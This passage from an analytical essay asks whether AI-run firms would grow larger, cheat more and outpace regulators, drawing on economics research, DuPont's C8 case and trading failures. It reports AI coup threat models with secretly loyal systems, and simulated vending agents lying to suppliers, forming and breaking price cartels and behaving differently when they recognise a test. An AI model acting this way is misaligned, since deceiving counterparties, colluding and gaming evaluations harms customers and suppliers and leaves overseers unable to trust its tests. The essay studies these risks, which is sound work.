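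Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that these losses don't limit even human-run firms if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a later paper that found fault with the mathematics. They also assume that once a layer has garbled an instruction, nobody further down can correct it. This is plausible for a spoken order that passes through five people, but less so when every worker can read the chief executive's original message, as every agent in an automated firm easily could.

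Agents given the same message won't necessarily act on it, though. The o3 copies in Yadav and colleagues' experiment all had the same instructions but often failed to share information. Nobody has shown that a large automated firm could convey 99% of its intentions at each layer.

There is some evidence that size holds human-run firms back. *Bureaucratic limits of firm size* (Canback, 2003) analysed 784 large American manufacturers and found that the disadvantages of size reduced their growth and profitability, while the advantages increased both. If AI removed most of the disadvantages and left the advantages, the largest firms would probably grow.

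### Reasons to expect giants

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suspect that the obstacles to firms' growth come from human nature. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words. Most also dislike work, so firms have to monitor them or pay them to try harder. Developers might be able to build AI agents without these limitations.

Hadfield and Koh also describe ways a firm's lead could help it get further ahead. As AI agents work, they produce data that can improve them, and the firm can give each improvement to all its agents. A firm with twice as many agents as a rival would then learn faster, and its costs might keep falling. AI agents might also apply what they learn in one industry to another. A company that had automated its warehouses could use much of the same knowledge to run a hospital's supply rooms.

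The shift to fewer, larger firms might be sudden. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. As it gets cheaper to keep many skills inside one firm, the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. If real economies behaved like this, regulators who watched for a gradual rise in concentration might get little warning.

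In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel gives another reason automation could favour large firms. A firm could buy better decisions by spending more on computing, and Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on its AI chief executive. That would be 10% of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 trillion, but a firm with sales of $1 billion couldn't afford it. If the extra computing improved every decision by even a few per cent, the larger firm would have an advantage that no small rival could match. The advantage would be much smaller if the first $1 million of computing brought most of the benefit.

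Patel then asks why such a firm would pay a supplier's mark-up when it could copy the supplier's skills. But he doubts that one firm would take over everything, because a firm needs customers and competitors to find out whether its plans work. Profits and losses show where it has gone wrong. If it bought all its suppliers, it would have to set prices between its own departments, and it could be wrong about them for years.

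### Reasons to expect many small firms

AI could also make outside suppliers cheaper to use. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents could very cheaply find prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that people keep them. An agent could negotiate with hundreds of suppliers at once and start months before anyone needed the goods. Shahidi and colleagues expect big shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they don't predict whether firms will grow or shrink overall.

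Markets with more agents won't necessarily run smoothly. When job applicants use AI to write cover letters, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. A firm choosing among ten thousand polished bids from suppliers could have the same trouble, and might decide to do the work itself.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make a more definite prediction in *The Headless Firm*. They think AI agents will make shared standards for exchanging data practical, so that small specialists can work together without belonging to one firm. If 100 suppliers all need to exchange data with each other and each pair needs its own connection, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 connections to maintain. With one shared standard, there are only 100. They expect such cooperation mainly in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as software or medicine, because a specialist there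 can spread the cost of keeping up to date over many clients.

Their prediction depends on checking. If five specialists each write part of a hospital's software, someone has to make sure that the parts work together. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their small firms will thrive only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in it. They also expect industries that need a lot of capital or face heavy regulation to resist the change. (Both founded a company that builds technology for this kind of business, so they have a stake in the prediction.)

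Even if they are right about small firms, a few companies could still dominate the supply of AI. Training a leading model has a high fixed cost, and Klein and Wieczorek say the companies that sell models and cloud computing may end up in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Shahidi and colleagues worry similarly about the few firms that control the computing power and data needed to build the best models. An economy might then have a thousand small firms all dependent on three suppliers, any of which could raise its prices or cut a customer off. The number of small firms would overstate how widely power was spread.

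### More firms, fewer employees

So far, the number of firms seems to be rising. Nordqvist's *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (2026) reports that the US Census Bureau counted 501,609 applications to start a business in October 2026. The bureau expected only 27,867 of them, about one in 18, to lead to a business with paid employees within a year. Duprey's *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (2026) suggests that AI may explain the boom. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) reports that applications have risen by 24% since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that they have grown fastest in the industries most exposed to AI.

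These figures are only suggestive. Many applications never become working businesses, and most applicants didn't hire anyone before ChatGPT either.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that AI is part of the cause. The study examined more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024. It divided the country into small areas and compared those that had produced AI patents in the 2010s with others in the same city that hadn't. After ChatGPT came out, the areas with AI expertise gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Across the country, this added up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms. Areas with expertise in other technologies showed no comparable rise.

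All of the increase came from small firms. Fewer large firms started up, and the new firms had fewer founders and shareholders. Cai and colleagues conclude that AI favours competition. But their data cover only firms starting up, so they can't show how many survive or whether large established firms are losing customers to the new ones.

Start-ups built around AI also have fewer staff. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) found that these firms were 25% smaller than similar start-ups without AI and had a roughly 15% lower share of managers, though investors valued them about as highly. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the 25% figure applies to start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, and that the gap was 12% in a broader sample. A firm with fewer employees may therefore be no less valuable, and once AI does most of the work, the number of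 employees will be a very poor measure of a firm's power.

### Concentration at the top

The largest American companies have also become a bigger part of the stock market. Carlson (2026) calculates in *It's a Concentrated World* that the ten most valuable companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, make up almost 40% of its value, up from 17% in 2015. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, puts the share of 41 AI-related companies at nearly 49%. In Bianco's comparison with earlier booms, only nineteenth-century railways had a larger share.

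A rise in the number of firms is compatible with a rise in concentration. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would be just as concentrated. Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms, one of which produces half of everything while the other 999 share the rest equally. Then

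H = 0.5² + 999 × (0.5 / 999)² ≈ 0.25

and 1 / 0.25 = 4. By this measure, the economy is as concentrated as one with four equal firms. Another thousand tiny firms would make almost no difference.

Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect in the future, so the stock market figures don't show that a few firms already produce 40% of output. Carlson notes that concentration tends to rise when the market is booming. The use of AI inside firms doesn't seem to have had much effect yet either. In a survey reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of firms said that AI had changed neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years. That could change if large firms learn to use AI sooner than others. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, warns that this could widen the gaps between firms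 even if they can all buy the same models.

Hadfield and Koh also caution that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power, which is the ability to raise prices without losing customers, and that market power doesn't always harm consumers. A firm that made up half the economy could still have rivals in every industry it entered. Its size would matter more for politics, since it could threaten to move many factories or stop paying a large part of a country's taxes.

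### A company with an army

The English East India Company probably held more power than any other firm in history. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. In 1765, after it had won several battles, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where tens of millions of people lived. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 and ruled much of India.

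The East India Company did enormous harm. It went on collecting taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people and perhaps several million. Its shareholders lived thousands of miles away, and few of them ever saw the results.

The company needed many people to hold this power. Most of its soldiers were Indians who served for pay. Indian bankers lent it money, and local officials helped it assess and collect taxes. Clerks in London drafted instructions that took months to reach Calcutta by sailing ship, so officials in India often had to act without them. Many of these officials also traded for themselves, sometimes at the company's expense, which is the kind of problem Williamson described.

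The East India Company also needed the British state. The Royal Navy protected its ships, and the government lent it £1.4 million when it nearly went bankrupt in the early 1770s. In return, Parliament took more control over the company. Parliament later ended its trading monopolies. Many of the company's own soldiers turned against it in a rebellion that began in the Bengal army in 1857, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territories.

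An automated company with the East India Company's ambitions could do without clerks, and perhaps eventually without soldiers. It would still need a state to tolerate it, unless it became strong enough to defeat one. Most of today's largest companies are much weaker than the East India Company was in this respect, since they have no territory or army and governments remain far more powerful than they are.

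### Taking power without many helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, and falls if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, who doubted that all of humanity would gradually lose power to AI, is more worried that a few people could use AI to take power from everyone else. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that very capable AI systems could replace the people whose refusal to help has often stopped such attempts.

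The more helpers a plot needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. As a rough calculation, suppose each helper has a 99% chance of going along with the plot and they all decide independently. The chance that all of them go along is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) if the plot needs 100 people, and about 95% if it needs five. Real plotters influence each other, so the true numbers could be quite different. A popular officer might bring a whole regiment along, and one refusal might encourage others.

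*AI-enabled coups*, the research organisation Forethought's summary of its own analysis, considers AI systems that are better than top human experts at things like strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks. It names the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and describes three conditions that would make a coup easier.

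One condition is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. If a president could replace officials with AI systems that obeyed only the president, nobody in the government would be left to object. Another is secret loyalty, in which someone involved in developing an AI system makes it serve them without its users knowing. A bank or an army might then depend on a system that was working for someone else. The last is exclusive access, in which a few people control the most capable systems and everyone else has only much weaker ones.

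Exclusive access depends partly on the number of firms. If ten companies had equally good systems, an attempt by one could meet resistance from the other nine. But a company's leaders could also use a system that their own staff couldn't see. An AI's loyalty to one leader depends on how people design and use it, so it could arise even in an economy with a thousand automated firms. A secret loyalty in a widely used base model could affect all of them.

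*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes to power. Plotters might subvert a country's existing armed forces, an elected leader might dismantle the checks on their own power, or a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces. Only the private route resembles the East India Company's. It also looks the hardest for a firm, because subverting an existing army would require much less construction than building large numbers of armed robots, which would need factories, materials and testing grounds that a government would have a good chance of noticing.

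One objection is that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems. Alignment is still unreliable, so a system that could seize a country for its owner might keep the country for itself. This might deter a cautious plotter, but it isn't very reassuring for the public, which would lose power either way if a reckless plotter went ahead.

AI systems could also make coups harder. If developers could build agents that refused unlawful orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, a government that used them might be safer than one whose soldiers could be bribed or frightened. Investigators could use AI to look for signs of a plot. Whether AI made coups easier or harder overall would depend on who controlled the systems and whether outsiders could check them. Davidson and colleagues give a plausible account of how AI could help someone stage a coup, but it concerns systems more capable than any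 that coup plotters have had, so it can't be tested directly against past coups.

To reduce the danger, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to make rules against misuse, inspect their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. That would give a country some protection if one provider's systems turned out to have a secret loyalty, but much less if all the providers had built on the same base model.

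## Whether a profit goal is pursued more ruthlessly without employees

Most corporate harm requires people to carry it out. Someone has to falsify accounts or release pollution, and that person may refuse, or may comply and later talk to a journalist. A fully automated firm has no such person, but it also has no managers who cheat to earn a bonus. Removing employees might therefore prevent some offences and make others easier, and much depends on how AI agents behave when told to make money.

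### How often firms cheat already

Economists can't count undetected frauds, so they estimate them indirectly. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and investors all examined these companies unusually closely.

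The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies before the scandal. If the extra scrutiny then exposed all their existing frauds, the share of fraud that normally comes to light is

D = (fraud rate found at other companies) / (fraud rate found at former Andersen clients)

If investigators found fraud at 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, for example, D, the share of frauds that come to light, would be a third. The real data also give a best estimate of a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large American companies were committing a fraud that later came to light and that counted as securities fraud (misleading investors about something important). Dividing 3.4% by D gives about 10%, the share of large companies committing securities fraud in any given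 year, whether or not it came to light. Dyck and colleagues put the cost at 1.6% of the value of all listed American companies each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

The true figure could be higher, since the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. It could also be lower if Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than other companies, although their rate of newly discovered fraud in 2004–2006 was about the same as everyone else's. Some of the cases may also have been honest mistakes, since they are only allegations and companies nearly always settle them out of court.

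Automation could remove one motive for these frauds. A manager who owns few shares may gain from lying to investors even if the company loses far more when the truth comes out. This is a principal-agent problem, and an AI manager with no salary, shares or career wouldn't have it in the same form. But in about a third of the securities frauds in an earlier dataset, the company was concealing another offence. For example, the auction house Sotheby's fixed prices with its rival Christie's and didn't tell its shareholders that part of its revenue depended on this. Price-fixing is profitable for the company itself, so an AI manager that cared only about profit would still have a reason to do it.

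### Who exposes fraud

Employees are an important source of information about fraud, but most cases come to light in other ways. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets, 7%.

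Suppose that a third of all frauds come to light and that nobody else would have exposed the ones that employees did. Without employees, the share that came to light would fall from about 33% to about 28%, a fairly small loss. The loss would be much larger in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds. If a third of healthcare frauds come to light too, the share would fall to about 20%. American law gives people who report fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and this happens most often in healthcare.

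These sums probably understate what employees contribute. The study credits only whoever began exposing a fraud, so it attributes the Enron case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the Enron employee whom the media called the whistleblower. Staff may also have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. A manager who expects employees to talk may decide not to commit fraud, and the data don't capture this deterrence.

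However, most employees have good reasons to keep quiet about wrongdoing. Of the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% alleged that their employers had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't blow the whistle again.

### DuPont and C8

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines how a company with thousands of employees can keep a profitable harm secret for decades. It reconstructs the decisions of the American chemical company DuPont from internal documents that came out in court.

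From 1951, DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. DuPont's chief toxicologist had found by the early 1960s that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that C8 didn't break down and built up in human blood. In 1981 DuPont learned of a study in which C8 had harmed unborn rats, and began monitoring the babies of seven pregnant workers. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but didn't tell the authorities or the neighbours.

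In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their own homes and from public fountains, and the samples contained the chemical C8. That May, the heads of the company's business units met to decide whether to stop using it, keep using it and burn the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on as before, and production more than doubled.

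An incinerator to burn the waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984 money. They estimate that not building it caused at least $369 million in harm, about twenty times as much. That estimate covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearby and excludes environmental damage.

For DuPont's shareholders, the sum that mattered was the expected penalty. The company eventually paid more than $1.1 billion, but much of it decades later. At an interest rate of 9.8%, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth

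670 / 1.098³³ ≈ $31 million

in 1984. All the penalties together came to about $100 million in 1984 money. A company that cared only about its shareholders would therefore have built the incinerator only if it expected to face those penalties with a probability above

18.8 / 100 ≈ 19%

Shapira and Zingales can't tell what probability the executives had in mind but argue that it was probably lower. DuPont paid only because several unlikely things happened. A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that a court could make the company hand them over. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they could prove they were ill. The lawyer's team then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people,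 which led scientists to link C8 to the six diseases.

The documents don't prove that anyone at DuPont consciously decided to hurt people. The scientists were unsure how much harm the chemical C8 did, and the executives chose not to find out. In 1991, when the scientists asked for money to study it, the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued."

### What employees added at DuPont

DuPont's employees had consciences and families, and some had contaminated tap water at home, yet the public learned almost nothing about the contamination until the lawsuits. The company numbered the copies of one memo and had its readers return them for shredding. An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving written evidence. Staff objected internally, but the executives overruled them.

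An automated DuPont might still have been worse in one respect. The company learned of some of the dangers by monitoring its workers, whose blood tests showed signs of liver trouble in 1978. A factory without workers would have lacked that early warning. The managers also set strict exposure limits for their employees but did nothing comparable for the neighbours, which fits the argument that firms take some care of people they need.

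In another respect, automation might have helped the victims. DuPont was the largest employer in the area, and many people feared that a lawsuit would lose them their jobs. Churchgoers shunned the farming family that sued. Local journalists wouldn't cover the story, partly because the company was the main advertiser. One state regulator signed an agreement with DuPont and later joined the consultancy that the company hired to carry it out. Fewer local people would have a reason to protect a firm with no employees, although it could still buy advertisements and pay consultants.

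An AI manager told to maximise shareholder value would probably have made the same decision in 1984, and for the same reason. It would not have retired before the lawsuits arrived, as the executives did, but it would have faced the same 9.8% interest rate. However, DuPont's executives had to overrule their doctors and lawyers, who later left evidence of what they thought. If copies of one model filled all these roles, they might not disagree, and there would then be no such evidence.

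The C8 case shows that a human-run company can cause great harm for profit without any employee stopping it. The case can't be used to estimate how common such decisions are, since Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it had an excellent reputation and seemed unlikely to do anything like this.

### Giving a machine a dishonest job

Experiments compare people and AI systems more directly. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave participants tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, and had them delegate the work to a machine or another person.

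Suppose you are paid more for reporting a higher die roll. You could tell a machine to report a six whatever the die shows, but that is plainly asking it to lie. You could instead give it examples to learn from, or tell it to aim for high earnings. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the study, reports that people asked for more cheating when they could use these vaguer methods, whether or not they had a choice about delegating.

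When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, they didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

This suggests that automation could weaken two restraints on cheating. Owners could tell an automated firm to raise profits without asking for anything dishonest, and its AI agents might be less likely than employees to object to any dishonesty this required. The prohibitions are an imperfect remedy, because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and want to prevent it.

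The experiment may overstate how often human employees would refuse dishonest orders, though, because a participant who refuses to lie about a small payment loses little, while an employee who refuses an order may lose a job. The AI models in the study are also more than a year old, and the results may not apply to their successors, which have behaved very differently from one version to the next.

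### A year with a vending machine

The most detailed evidence about newer models comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. It starts with $500, its task is to make as much money as it can, and its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI, the second version added difficulties such as adversarial suppliers. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

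Scores on Vending-Bench have risen quickly. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average balance of just over $8,000, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. The table combines the September balances with the conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
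|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never joined a cartel |

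AI models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the correct figure in front of it at the time, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Some of the lies were elaborate. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had agreed with one supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old prices. It also claimed to have bought from the old supplier for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for each soft drink. It asked for a lower price, was refused, and then told a competing supplier that it was already getting that price. The competing supplier matched it.

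An older model, Opus 4.6, had been just as deceptive. According to the website Claude World, it won a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", when it was also buying from competitors.

These results show that recent models will sometimes deceive people for profit when nobody has told them to. But they compare AI models only with each other, and a human buyer might well tell the same lies. They therefore can't show that an AI manager is more ruthless than a person would be with the same machine and instructions.

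The table also suggests that a model can succeed without deceit. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied, while the three newest models in the table all lied and earned less. Running GPT-6 Astra costs $810 per simulated year, against $104 for the dishonest GPT-6 Sol, but it still earns about $380 more after these costs are subtracted. An owner who looked only at the accounts would see little difference between the two. This is reassuring about whether honesty reduces profits, but less reassuring about which manager owners would choose, since GPT-6 Sol would be more profitable if GPT-6 Astra cost $500 more per year.

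### Cartels among the machines

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 compete in the Arena. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models emailed each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices after learning they would share a busy San Francisco street.

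The cartel wasn't very stable. Reece (2026) recounts that all three models were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. By Andon Labs' count, reported on the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 once abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week.

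For the customers, this treachery was helpful. A firm that lies to its suppliers may also lie to its fellow conspirators, and a cartel whose members cheat can't keep prices high for long. Ruthlessness could therefore limit one kind of harm, at least until the firms found a way to enforce their agreements. (Research on pricing software, which can raise prices without any emails at all, is a separate matter.)

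Opus 5 also tried to gain control over its rivals. Without being told to, it started a wholesale business and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. An earlier Anthropic model had tried something similar. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes that model's plan for a competitor, which included "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." An email from a human manager saying this would be useful evidence in a competition case, but many human managers have had the same idea.

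### Better conduct in some versions

Developers can reduce this behaviour, but the improvement hasn't been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found in May that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and had largely dropped their deceptive tactics, but also earned less. In June the deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price. In separate internal simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In July, Opus 5 took part in cartels in every Arena game. By September, Opus 5.5 had considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but was still lying to suppliers.

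Andon Labs used to cite OpenAI's models as examples of scoring well without misconduct, and GPT-6 Astra still fits that description. But GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept selling stock it had promised to withdraw.

A firm that replaced its managers with one of these models could therefore behave differently after any update. It might refuse to fix prices under one version and propose a cartel under the next, without its owners having asked for either. In a human-run firm, staff turn over gradually, and new employees learn what their colleagues will tolerate. An update could also improve an automated firm's conduct faster than any human-run firm could improve its own, since retraining one model would improve every manager built on it.

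Opus 5.5's refusals also show that an AI agent can supply some of the restraint expected of employees, but its restraint was selective. A person who objects to price-fixing will usually object to inventing a price history too, while a model may have learned to avoid only one of them. Rules against particular offences also wouldn't necessarily fix the weakness that Shen and colleagues found in some teams of agents, where no member considered the whole problem. An agent that followed the law in general, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would be more useful than one that had only learned to avoid particular offences.

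### A simulated business and a real one

A simulated supplier can't sue, warn other suppliers or call the police, and no real customer goes without a refund. Because the score depends only on the balance after one year, a model also has little reason to protect a reputation that would help it in the second year. Human managers whose bonuses depend on this year's profit have a similar incentive, but they usually expect to need a good reputation afterwards.

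The models may also detect that they are in a simulation. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, explains why. The model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly. Its suspicions were partly right, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies.

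A low score under these conditions isn't good evidence that Fable 5.2 would manage a firm poorly, nor would good behaviour be good evidence that it would manage one honestly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of its attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of its instructions that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it raises the possibility that tests will make newer models look more honest than they are.

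Developers' own tests have the same difficulty. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, the model showed signs of taking the situation for a test, and this influenced a real choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

A model could also behave worse because it knows it is in a simulation. People who would never rob a bank do so in video games, and an AI model might likewise lie to a supplier it knows is imaginary. TechFeed reports that Anthropic had found that Opus 5 was its least deceptive recent model only days before Andon Labs published the cartel results. Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't find the video game defence reassuring, because nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

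Real businesses have so far had almost the opposite problem. In Project Vend, customers took advantage of the AI manager. But those customers could argue, joke and plead with it, and the models were older. A firm run by a model like GPT-6 Sol might be harder to exploit, and its suppliers would then have more to worry about than the office shop's customers did.

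## Whether outsiders can stop a fast firm in time

The danger from an AI manager that cheats or makes mistakes depends partly on how long it can continue before outsiders stop it. DuPont released C8 for decades before lawsuits made it pay. A firm that makes decisions much faster may do far more harm in the same period, unless regulators, courts or customers also react faster.

### Harm before correction

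The basic relation is

H = d × h × t

where H is the harm a firm does before anyone corrects it, d is the number of harmful decisions it makes per day, h is the average harm per decision, and t is the number of days until someone intervenes. Suppose a lender makes one unlawful loan a day, each costs the borrower $10,000, and a regulator takes 30 days to stop it. The harm is then $300,000. The table shows what happens if the lender speeds up.

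| Unlawful loans per day | Harm if the regulator takes 30 days | Time the regulator has if harm is to stay at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | 30 days |
| 10 | $3 million | 3 days |
| 100 | $30 million | About 7 hours |
| 1,000 | $300 million | About 43 minutes |

If a firm makes harmful decisions a hundred times as fast, outsiders must therefore respond a hundred times as fast. But a firm that makes decisions faster doesn't always make harmful ones faster. If an AI lender makes a hundred times as many loans and each is a hundredth as likely to break the law, d stays the same.

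Holding total output equal also limits the effect. Ten automated lenders that replaced 1,000 human-run ones would make no more loans per day in total. But each could switch a tenth of all lending to a bad new policy within seconds. A human-run bank would have to train its staff in the policy first, and somebody might spot the mistake at the first few branches.

Physical work still slows down both kinds of firm. A chemical plant might take two years to build, which gives inspectors time to object. Once the plant is running, a manager who thinks quickly doesn't increase the amount of waste it releases each day.

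The response time t is the time needed to notice the harm, decide what to do and make the firm comply. If these steps take 20, 60 and 10 days, software that detects the harm instantly cuts the total only from 90 days to 70. Regulators who automate their monitoring but still need two months to decide what to do won't keep up with a much faster firm.

### The Flash Crash

Financial markets have the most experience of stopping fast software. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together.

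According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, bets on the S&P 500 worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. It finished in 20 minutes, while the same investor had earlier needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand.

Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and then traded them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold even faster.

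At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's software automatically halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where they had been moments before, some at a penny a share or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The futures exchange could stop the crash without understanding it because it had chosen in advance what would trigger a halt. Finding the causes took much longer. Regulators published their main findings almost five months later, and in 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash. If outsiders could stop a fast firm only after an investigation, most of the harm would already be done.

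### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two years after the Flash Crash, staff at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about 10% of all trading in American shares, struggled to stop their own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new code on seven of the firm's eight order-sending servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change to the code had left the function unable to tell when it had filled an order.

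When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly

460 / 45 ≈ $10 million per minute

Knight's systems began emailing staff about the error at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before trading opened, and sent 97 emails in all. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Senior staff later saw very large holdings building up in one account, but their monitoring software couldn't block orders. Nothing enforced the account's $2 million limit, and Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

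The technology team tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading, but one attempt made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which brought back the faulty function on those servers too.

People caused part of this failure. One person forgot the eighth server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. An AI system might well have checked all eight. But once the mistake was made, the router's speed left very little time to correct it.

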